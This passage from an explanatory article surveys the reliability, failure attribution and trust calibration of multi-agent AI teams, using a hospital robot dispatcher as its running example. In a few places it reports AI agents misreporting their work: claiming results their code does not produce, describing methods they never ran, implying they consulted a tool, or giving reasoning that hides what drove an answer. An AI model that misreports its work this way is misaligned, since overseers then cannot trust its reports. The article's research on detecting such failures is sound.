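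Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely noticeable one on GAIA. Even the newest models often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Newer agents' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

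The slow rise in the overall score is more striking because the predictability formula partly rewards accuracy. An agent that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task scores 0.76 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, even if it cannot predict which tasks it will fail. Some of the increase in the overall score should therefore have come automatically from the increase in accuracy.

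The good results for tool faults, however, may be partly due to an easy test. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published procedure the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Under that procedure, the agent has to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many models, which is a concern for a dispatcher that has to read whatever nurses type.

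Rabanser and colleagues tested only agents working alone, and leave teams, where one agent's failure can spread to others, for later work. Their metrics could work for a team with little change, by treating the team as one agent and repeating its tasks. The researchers used one arrangement of software and tools for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. AI companies have released newer models since the tests, so the scores describe the models of mid-2026 and earlier.

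### Would better models make these scores redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately until models are perfect. They are responding to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state complete confidence every time, but models still make mistakes on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user, as the two dispatchers with 60% accuracy do. A model can also score well on a benchmark and then do much worse when someone rewords the instructions.

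The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. If an agent's accuracy is $a$, its consistency cannot be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum rises from 0.04 at 60% accuracy to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a separate consistency score can add less information as models become more accurate.

A model can have high accuracy on a benchmark and still not be robust or safe. It could solve every task as written but fail whenever a nurse uses an abbreviation. It could also complete every task while breaking a rule, such as by skipping an identity check.

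An agent with a perfect benchmark score may still fail many times in use. If an agent solved all 165 GAIA tasks, and those tasks were a random sample of its future work, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 1.8%. At 300 requests a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean more than five failures a day. For a perfect score on the 26 tasks from τ-bench, the bound would be 11%.

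## Execution records and the interpretability of teams

A hospital that counts five failures a day still has to work out what to repair. Its engineers would start with the execution records, logs of what each agent received, what it produced and which tools it used. How much these logs help depends on how interpretable the team is, but researchers use "interpretable" to mean three different things.

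### Prediction, faithfulness and tracing

Suppose a robot waits at the lift until a blood sample is too old to use. A technician who has seen this before may predict that the robot will wait there again tomorrow, without knowing why. The robot's software may generate an explanation, such as that the robot was giving way to a bed, which could be true or merely plausible. The technician may also trace the late sample to the dispatcher, which sent the wrong robot, and still be unable to predict what the team will do tomorrow.

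| Meaning | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Can a person say what the team will do? | Share of new situations in which the person's forecast is right |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation name the real cause? | Change in the probability of the action when only the named factor changes |
| Traceability | Which agent and which step led to the failure? | Share of failures in which a method names the right agent, or the right step |

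Predictability has to be measured with people, but variation between repeated runs limits how high it can be, because nobody can reliably predict a team that behaves differently each time. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 example teams of language models at least 20 times each. For each pair of a team's runs, they divided the number of links (one agent calling another) that occurred in both runs by the number that occurred in at least one, so identical sets of links score 1. The average was 0.86, but a similar score for the order of the calls averaged only 0.65. An observer of most of these teams could therefore learn which agents call which, but would often be wrong about which agent comes next. A travel-planning team whose agents take turns in a fixed rotation scored 1 on both measures.

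To test faithfulness, an engineer changes only the factor given in the explanation. If the robot waits in 95% of trials with a bed nearby and 20% without one, the results support the explanation. If it waits in 95% of trials either way, the explanation is wrong.

### Decision trees, credit and learned codes

Policy distillation trains a simple model, often a decision tree, to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions like "Is the lift occupied?" that ends in an action. The engineer runs the network, records what it observed and did, and fits a tree to these examples. The tree makes slightly different choices, so it gets into situations that the network never encountered. The engineer therefore also runs the tree, checks what the network would have done in those situations, and fits the tree again with the new examples. Fidelity is the share of situations in which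 the tree and the network choose the same action.

Small mismatches add up in a team. If three robots' trees each match their networks in 95% of situations, and the mismatches are independent, all three match in only 86%. MAVIPER, which Stephanie Milani and colleagues published in 2022, therefore grows the trees together, so that each accounts for what the others are likely to do. In tests that included traffic signals, a successor, HYDRAVIPER (2025), matched the performance of the best earlier methods in a fraction of the running time.

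If the hospital lets the trees control the robots, anyone who reads a tree sees the rule the robots follow. If the networks stay in control and the trees only explain them, the remaining 5% matters a lot, because it may consist of the unusual situations in which the robots fail. To be readable, trees also need inputs that mean something to a person, such as whether the lift is occupied rather than the brightness of a single pixel.

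A tree describes what one robot does, but not how much it contributed to the team's result. This is the problem of credit assignment. A well-known solution, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares the joint action with what would have happened on average if agent $i$ alone had chosen again:

$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the team's expected return, $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. A negative $A_i$ means the agent did worse than its own average.

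Comparisons of this kind double-count when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose a sample is late if and only if robot A takes the slow corridor and robot B blocks the lift, and each does so in 30% of runs, independently. In a run where both did, letting either robot alone choose again lowers the chance of a late sample from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but letting both choose again lowers the chance by only 0.91, to 0.09. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each robot's effect over the possible orders in which they choose again. A robot's effect is 0.7 if it goes first and 0.21 if it goes second, so each robot's share is 0.455, and the shares add up to 0.91.

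Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tried this on an artificial case with the same structure, in which one agent made both mistakes, in separate steps. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the mistakes and about zero for an irrelevant third step. This confirms that the estimator works where the answer is known, but not that it works on real teams. For cooperating agents, the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that keeps everything before a decision fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares what follows.

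Robots that learned to communicate may use signals that no person designed. To find out whether a signal means "corridor blocked", an engineer can count how often robots send it near blocked corridors. But a signal can reflect the sender's situation without any teammate using it, as Ryan Lowe and colleagues pointed out in 2019. So the engineer also has to swap the signal for another, keep everything else the same, and see whether the receiver acts differently. Engineers can also make the signals readable from the start. Huao Li and colleagues (2024) trained agents to keep their messages close to the numerical representations of English sentences. The agents did their tasks as well as before and learned to communicate sooner.

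### What readable messages leave out

Agents built on language models write messages in English, but these messages may not explain the agents' actions. A message is itself an output of the model, and ordinary training does not force it to describe what produced the action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models of that time then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, but their written reasoning gave other explanations and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

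An execution record can expose some mismatches between what agents report and what they did. According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent's report may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that answered a question about distance as if it had consulted a route planner, although it had received no route.

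The record also has to include what each agent read. A robot that reports "north lift closed" may have misread a sign or be repeating what the dispatcher wrote, and its message looks the same in both cases. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that recorded only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably work out where the failure began.

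### Fourteen failure modes

Most failures come without an error message. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 75% were answers that looked plausible but were unusable, so someone has to read the records to find out what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most widely used taxonomy of team failures, which is based on such reading. Six expert annotators studied runs of seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They derived the categories from the failures they found, labelled runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

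| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
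| Verification | Stopping too early; checking nothing or only part of the result; checking incorrectly |

Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the annotators had assigned their labels at random. The correction is large for rare labels. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), raters agreed in 95% of cases on whether an agent had used a tool unnecessarily, but kappa was only 0.23. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 93.5%, which raters would reach by giving the label to some 3% of cases at random.

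The agreement of 0.88 came after rounds of discussion, and later annotators have not always agreed as closely. Luan and colleagues condensed the taxonomy into four categories, trained three annotators, and obtained a kappa of 0.62 for the main category of each failure. Their task was harder in one respect, because the annotators had to pick one main category even where several applied. In 74% of failures, the three chose the same event as the place to intervene.

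### Debates that fail to correct themselves

A list of failure modes does not show which of them decide the outcome. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a question over several rounds. The tasks came from fields including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. A language model assigned most of the failure labels, and a run could have several. On a sample of 200 runs, the model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the runs, and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4%.

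The first figure is unsurprising, because when a discussion contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer, the mistake has almost by definition gone uncorrected. The comparison with 500 successful runs is more informative. It excludes programming tasks and adjusts for the mix of the other tasks, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Kind of error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
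| Recovery and correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus and decision | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed runs, and 91.2% of the successful runs contained at least one error. The failed runs differed in that agents settled on an answer too soon, or kept a wrong reading of the question after someone had corrected it. The labels may be biased, because the labelling model was not given the outcomes of the successful runs, whereas the labels for failed runs came from summaries of what had gone wrong. This could have inflated the gap in recovery errors, but it is harder to see why it would have left the reasoning errors equal.

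This taxonomy has no separate group for verification, but several of its groups include unchecked evidence and untested answers. The votes also show that checking matters, because discussion mostly preserved the majority's initial answer. When most agents started out wrong, the majority stayed wrong in about two thirds of runs, and when most started out right, the group kept the right answer in about nine tenths. Letting agents search for documents cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

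### Finding the agent and the step

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, measures how well a program can trace a failure to its source. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent whose planning and tool modules count as separate components. Given the record of a run, the program must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it when it should have, the verifier counts as the responsible agent, because the run could still have been saved until the verifier missed the error. This rule concerns responsibility as much as cause, and a hospital using such a system might reasonably want to repair both agents.

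The table gives average results for a language-model agent that could search the record.

| What the program had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full record, but not the task's correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| The full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In two of the systems, runs averaged between 20 and 30 calls to a language model, so a random guess at the step would be right about 4% of the time. An accuracy of 30% is much better, but an engineer relying on it would still look at the wrong step in seven failures out of ten.

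For one system, Magentic-One, the program found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred early, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those that occurred late. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effects until much later, whereas a late error usually leaves a visible contradiction nearby. The other two systems showed no such trend, so it may be due more to Magentic-One's long cycles of planning and replanning than to features of teams in general.

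Part of the difficulty may lie in the question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one. TraceElephant's annotators did agree less on the step than on the agent, with first-round agreement of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent on a scale like kappa's.

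### Running the failure again

An attribution is a hypothesis, and *DoVer* (2025) proposes treating it as one by intervening in the run and observing the result. In counterfactual replay, the engineer restores the team to the moment before a suspected step, changes that step or lets the agent choose again, and then lets the run continue. Since language models behave randomly, this takes many repetitions. Let $V(h_t)$ be the probability of success if the team continues from its history $h_t$ after step $t$. The loss at step $t$ is then

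$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

Suppose the hospital replays a late delivery in a simulator, 20 times from each point:

| Restart after this step | Samples on time | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse sends the request | 16 of 20 | – |
| Dispatcher assigns robot B | 6 of 20 | 50 points |
| Robot B chooses a corridor | 5 of 20 | 5 points |
| Robot B joins the queue for the lift | 0 of 20 | 25 points |

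The dispatcher's choice did the most damage, but the delivery became hopeless only at the lift, which is the step TraceElephant's definition would select. Two competent analysts could therefore name different agents without either misreading the record. "Hopeless" is also an estimate, since 20 restarts without a success only rule out a chance of success above about 14%.

Replaying a failed run from a chosen step is informative only if the earlier steps stay fixed. Luan and colleagues kept them fixed by recording every reply from a model or tool and reusing those replies until the chosen step. Across 536 failures of three team frameworks, replay reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. Most replays held only two or three events fixed, and everything after the chosen step ran live. In one case, a website refused a request it had answered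 the first time.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence of what caused a failure. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In another case, a team that could not find Chicago's snow records passed on a rerun by guessing the answer from general patterns. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success, so it is vulnerable to the same problem. If each rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, a test with five attempts would count a harmless step as responsible 41% of the time.

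Luan and colleagues intervened once per run at a step that showed symptoms of failure, and repaired 20.2% of the runs. In the control conditions, intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.3%. The symptoms were evidently informative, but the agents also received advice suited to the symptom, so choosing the right step explains only part of the gain.

Letting an agent choose again at an early step also lets every later agent choose again. An irrelevant early step can therefore appear to matter because the decisive one comes after it. Shah addresses this by selecting the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. Replay is also limited to settings that engineers can restore, such as simulators, because they cannot undo a physical action like a robot handing over the wrong medicine.

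### When judges disagree

Because reading records takes a long time, researchers often give the job to language models, known as judges. For *ReCast* (2026), three judges marked the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. They were unanimous in 51% of the runs and split two to one in 23%, and people reviewed the remaining 26%. Ma and colleagues gave three judges the same final answers, correct answers and definitions. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right, but not on the type of failure. When a team replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge labelled this an empty answer and another labelled it a wrong fact.

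Agreement among judges would not show that they had found the step that caused a failure, either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges' labels with $\Delta_t$, the measured loss in the agent's chance of success at each step, in 47 failed runs of a single coding agent. At 66% of the steps the judges labelled, the chance of success did not fall. Judges from different model generations chose the same step in at most 21 of 57 runs. Two closely related judges agreed in 52 of 57, but that is hardly independent confirmation.

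These results do not prove that the judges were always wrong. If an agent was almost certain to make a particular mistake eventually, its chance of success was already low beforehand, so the step containing the mistake shows little loss. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, so no single step was the right answer. But the labels were a poor basis for choosing where to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the point their measurements indicated would raise the agent's success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

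Any statistic based on a judge's verdicts inherits these problems. The two newest judges found a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones. They may well have been right about the successful runs, since most of Pitre and colleagues' successful debates also contained errors. But their verdicts would be almost useless for measuring failure. At those rates, the judges would flag 82% of runs from a team that fails on 10% of its tasks, and 89% from a team that fails on 50%. Changing the judge could easily shift the figure by more than those seven percentage points.

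The usual safeguard is for people to check a sample of the verdicts. Luan and colleagues reviewed 72 of the decisions behind their reproduction rates and confirmed five errors. In all five, the judge had missed a repetition of the original failure, so the true rates are probably a little higher than reported.

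## Experiments on explanation and trust

A nurse who receives a delivery plan from the dispatcher has no time to read execution records before deciding whether to follow it. Psychologists studied such decisions long before language models existed, in people using autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. The formal models of cognitive trust treat trust as a belief, which puts it one step earlier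 in this sequence.

Reliance is imperfect evidence of trust. A nurse who trusts the AI dispatcher may still phone a porter because the computer is slow, and a nurse who distrusts it may follow its plan because nobody has time to make another. Neither trust nor reliance shows that the dispatcher deserves to be trusted.

Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits the controllers could have provided.

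Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has poor resolution if it changes little with a system's reliability, as when a nurse trusts a dispatcher that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Trust is specific if it depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment, as when the nurse trusts robot A more than robot B, or trusts both less after a software update. Specific trust is hard to develop in a team of agents, because a nurse who sees a late sample may not know which agent delayed it.

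### Two nurses with the same acceptance rate

Suppose that 95% of the dispatcher's plans are correct. Nurse A accepts 90% of the correct plans and 60% of the wrong ones, so the overall acceptance rate is

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.60=88.5\%$$

This is below the dispatcher's accuracy, so nurse A looks slightly too cautious. Nurse B has the same overall rate but accepts hardly any wrong plans:

| Out of 2,000 plans | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Overall acceptance |
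|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 1,710 of 1,900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 88.5% |
| Nurse B | 1,767 of 1,900 (93%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 88.5% |

Nurse A's over-reliance barely affects the overall rate because wrong plans are rare. Even if nurse A accepted every wrong plan, the rate would rise only to 90.5%.

Nurse A's trust may still be well calibrated. A nurse who correctly believes the dispatcher is right 95% of the time, and knows nothing else about a plan, has good reason to accept it. To catch the wrong plans, a nurse needs information the dispatcher lacks, such as news that the north lift has just broken down. According to a study cited in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), calibrating people's trust is not enough to improve their decisions, and this may be why.

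### Questionnaires, advice and bets

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that questionnaires written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what happens in teams that combine people and agents. General attitudes can also predict behaviour poorly. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

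Another method is to ask people a question, show them a machine's advice, and let them answer again. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 89 participants and measured how far their second estimates moved towards the advice. If a nurse expects a delivery to take 20 minutes, the dispatcher predicts 30, and the nurse revises the estimate to 25, the advice has a weight of one half.

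For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. They measure how often people switch to correct advice and how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Nurse A's 90% is a less precise measure of reliance because it includes plans the nurse would have chosen without the advice.

Experimenters can also test trust by having people risk money. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot moving objects and let them bet money on the robot or on a coin toss. Successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. In trust games like Alice and Bob's, the amount a player invests indicates trust, but it also depends on the player's generosity and appetite for risk.

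### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explaining an AI system's advice can make people more likely to accept it without improving their decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the people were on their own. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

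In the hospital, this effect could easily be mistaken for an improvement. If explanations raised nurse A's acceptance of correct plans from 90% to 96%, and of wrong plans from 60% to 80%, the nurse's overall acceptance rate would be 95.2%, almost equal to the dispatcher's accuracy. A manager might conclude that the nurse's trust was well calibrated, even though the nurse would be accepting a third more of the wrong plans.

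Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In five experiments with 731 participants, people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Whether they relied on it too much depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much a correct answer paid. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefits of doing so.

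This would account for both results. Highlighted words in a review don't make it much easier to judge whether the classification is right, but a path drawn through a maze can be much quicker to check than to find. The dispatcher should therefore give reasons that a nurse can verify, such as "the north lift is closed until noon", instead of "this route is the most efficient". Such a reason helps the nurse catch a wrong plan even if it doesn't accurately describe how the dispatcher reached that plan.

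It is less clear what happens when people can question the AI system at length. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a conversation could reveal more about an adviser's competence, but also gives the adviser more opportunity to persuade.

### Advice from several agents

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people decide better with several AI advisers than with one in *More Isn't Always Better*. In the main study, 260 participants each judged 50 profiles. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases and gave an explanation.

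Three advisers were slightly better than one on income and dating. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Three advisers did not significantly improve predictions about reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

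| Task | Switched to correct advice, advisers unanimous | Switched to correct advice, advisers split | Resisted wrong advice, advisers unanimous | Resisted wrong advice, advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance, but it may have been sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when they split. The panels' advisers were decision trees trained on the same data, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers.

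### When one agent fails

After one robot fails, a nurse may lose trust in that robot alone or in all the robots. Researchers call the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone lowered both their trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it.

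People differ in how their opinion of one agent affects their trust in another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which some people's ratings of one agent moved towards their opinion of the other, fewer people's moved away from it, and some people's did not move. Experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

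Design can also affect trust. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, compared automated systems whose components shared one voice with systems that used four voices. When the components shared a voice, one component's failure changed trust in all of them. With four voices, it changed trust only in the component that failed. The number of voices did not affect how people used the system, so the effect on trust did not extend to reliance.

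System-wide trust is sometimes justified. The hospital's three robots trained in the same simulator, so if one misreads a glass door, the others probably will too. Giving each robot its own voice could then make nurses too confident in the two that have not failed yet. Telling nurses whether the cause was a worn wheel on one robot or a gap in the training of all three would be more useful.

The type of failure also affects trust. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) describes another experiment by Chung and Yang, in which a human leader directed one person and two agents in moving blocks. Leaders lost trust in agents with low ability, and were even more sensitive to low integrity. The difference between ability and integrity roughly matches the distinction between competence and disposition in cognitive trust.

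People have to identify the right agent before they can adjust their trust in it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 participants play six rounds of a naval game with one AI adviser for defence and one for attack. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, but after bad rounds, participants who kept their defensive strategy often delayed their attacks. They also became more cautious after heavy losses than after large wins, a moderate effect ($r=0.30$) that did not appear clearly with milder results. Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong adviser. This is plausible, but they inferred blame from changes in strategy, and a player could delay an attack without blaming anyone.

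### Language models that check their teammates

Agents in a team also have to decide when to rely on one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested six language models in a survival game in which each of four agents knows one part of a password. Three agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth is scripted to be wrong sometimes. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer for each part, but not the answer itself.

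In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check one part for itself, or submit a complete password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks when it has memory of earlier games than when it doesn't. When D was always right, the four more capable models made 58% to 85% fewer checks. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

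Chen also made D fail once, in the first game, and looked at the share of later checks aimed at D. Compared with the versions without memory, this share rose sharply for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the two Claude models. Chen concludes that the first two concentrate on the culprit, while the Claude models check the whole team. Multiplying the shares by the total number of checks, and comparing the result with a D that never failed, suggests a different picture:

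| Checks per game (approximate) | Of D, never wrong | Of D, wrong once | Of the others, D never wrong | Of the others, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.38 | 1.12 | 4.31 | 4.05 |

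Suspicion of the other teammates increased most in Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models that supposedly target the culprit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to the failure. Each model had only five runs with a reliable D and ten with the early failure, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Checking everyone can also be reasonable in this game, because an agent's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part.

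Two failures in a row had a larger effect than two failures four games apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D after the consecutive failures and 24% after the separated ones, even though the separated failures included a more recent one. An agent that only counted failures, or gave more weight to recent ones, would not behave like this.

Constant checking did not keep agents alive. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks and had the lowest score in every condition, and 99% of its deaths in games with an unreliable D occurred because nobody submitted a password. This result depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay. In other settings delay may be the right choice, as when a dispatcher holds back a doubtful order for morphine.

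### Belief or imitation?

Chengxing Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 agents behaved much like people in trust games. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows that a model believes anything about its partner. Chen defines trust only by what agents do with a partner's record and makes no claim about the models' internal states.

On one view, a model has a belief about D if something inside it carries information about D's reliability and guides its choices. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for internal states of this general kind. They were able to use a model's internal activity to identify what characters in a story believed, and altering that activity changed the model's answers about the characters. However, following a short story differs from tracking a teammate's record over many games.

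On the other view, the model is playing a part. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) recommend describing chatbots as role-playing characters, which avoids assuming that they have beliefs as people do. A model was trained on many stories about unreliable friends, and may continue an interaction the way those stories usually go. Trust games are especially open to this explanation because economists have published so much about how people play them. Chen's game is less familiar, but the explanation could apply there too, because two failures in a row fit a story about an unreliable teammate better than two separate ones.

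One Claude Opus agent cited a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern", but an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision, so they cannot establish whether its checks depend on another agent's record. A better test would be to alter the notes that agents carry from game to game, for instance by swapping D's record with another agent's, and see whether their checks change to match.

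If the dispatcher has a stable belief about robot B, it should use the same estimate when it states a probability, places a bet or decides whether to check B's report, so a measurement from one task would be informative about the others. If the dispatcher is imitating text, it may follow a different pattern in each task. A questionnaire would then reveal little beyond how people tend to answer questionnaires, and the hospital would have to test the dispatcher with the wording and tasks it uses on the wards.

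An engineer could test how far a measurement carries over by describing a robot with a poor record as "experienced and dependable" and a robot with a good record as "new and untested". If the dispatcher bases its checks on the descriptions, its trust depends on wording that an attacker could exploit. If it bases them on the records, it may still be imitating people, because people in stories also learn from experience. Even then, the engineer can count how many correct and how many wrong reports the dispatcher accepts from the robots, as with the nurses.

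## Simulated societies: emerging norms, fairness and collective failure

A test of one dispatcher's trust in robot B shows little about what happens when dozens of agents deal with one another for months. Researchers study that question in simulated societies, which are computer simulations where many agents, each with its own memory and policy, interact repeatedly under fixed rules. They measure patterns across the whole group. The method is older than language models. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which mild preferences about neighbours produced strong segregation.

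Such a simulation can show that certain local rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they cause it outside the simulation, because other rules might produce it too. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare simulations with records of systems in use.

### Telling a norm from a coincidence

Suppose that after a month, all the robots in a simulated hospital keep to the left of the corridor. Under the loosest definition, this is a norm because most agents do it. Other definitions also require agents to expect it of one another, so that a robot plans its route assuming oncoming robots will keep left. Stricter definitions add enforcement, such as other robots refusing to give way to one that drives on the right. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), agents enforce emergent norms informally, by sanctioning, rewarding or judging their peers without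 a central authority.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, turn a strict definition into three tests, none of which requires knowing how the agents work inside:

1. Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If it persists and never depended on their reactions, something else explains it. The robots may keep left because the chargers are on the left.
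3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

The third test excludes competition that always ends the same way. Firms that trade shares by computer lose profits to faster rivals, so every such market ends in a race for the highest possible speed. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with pricing algorithms that Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020. Those algorithms answered price cuts with temporary price wars, and across 1,000 runs with identical settings they settled on different prices, all above the competitive level. This behavior seems to meet all three tests for a norm, though it is bad for customers.

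### A naming game among language models

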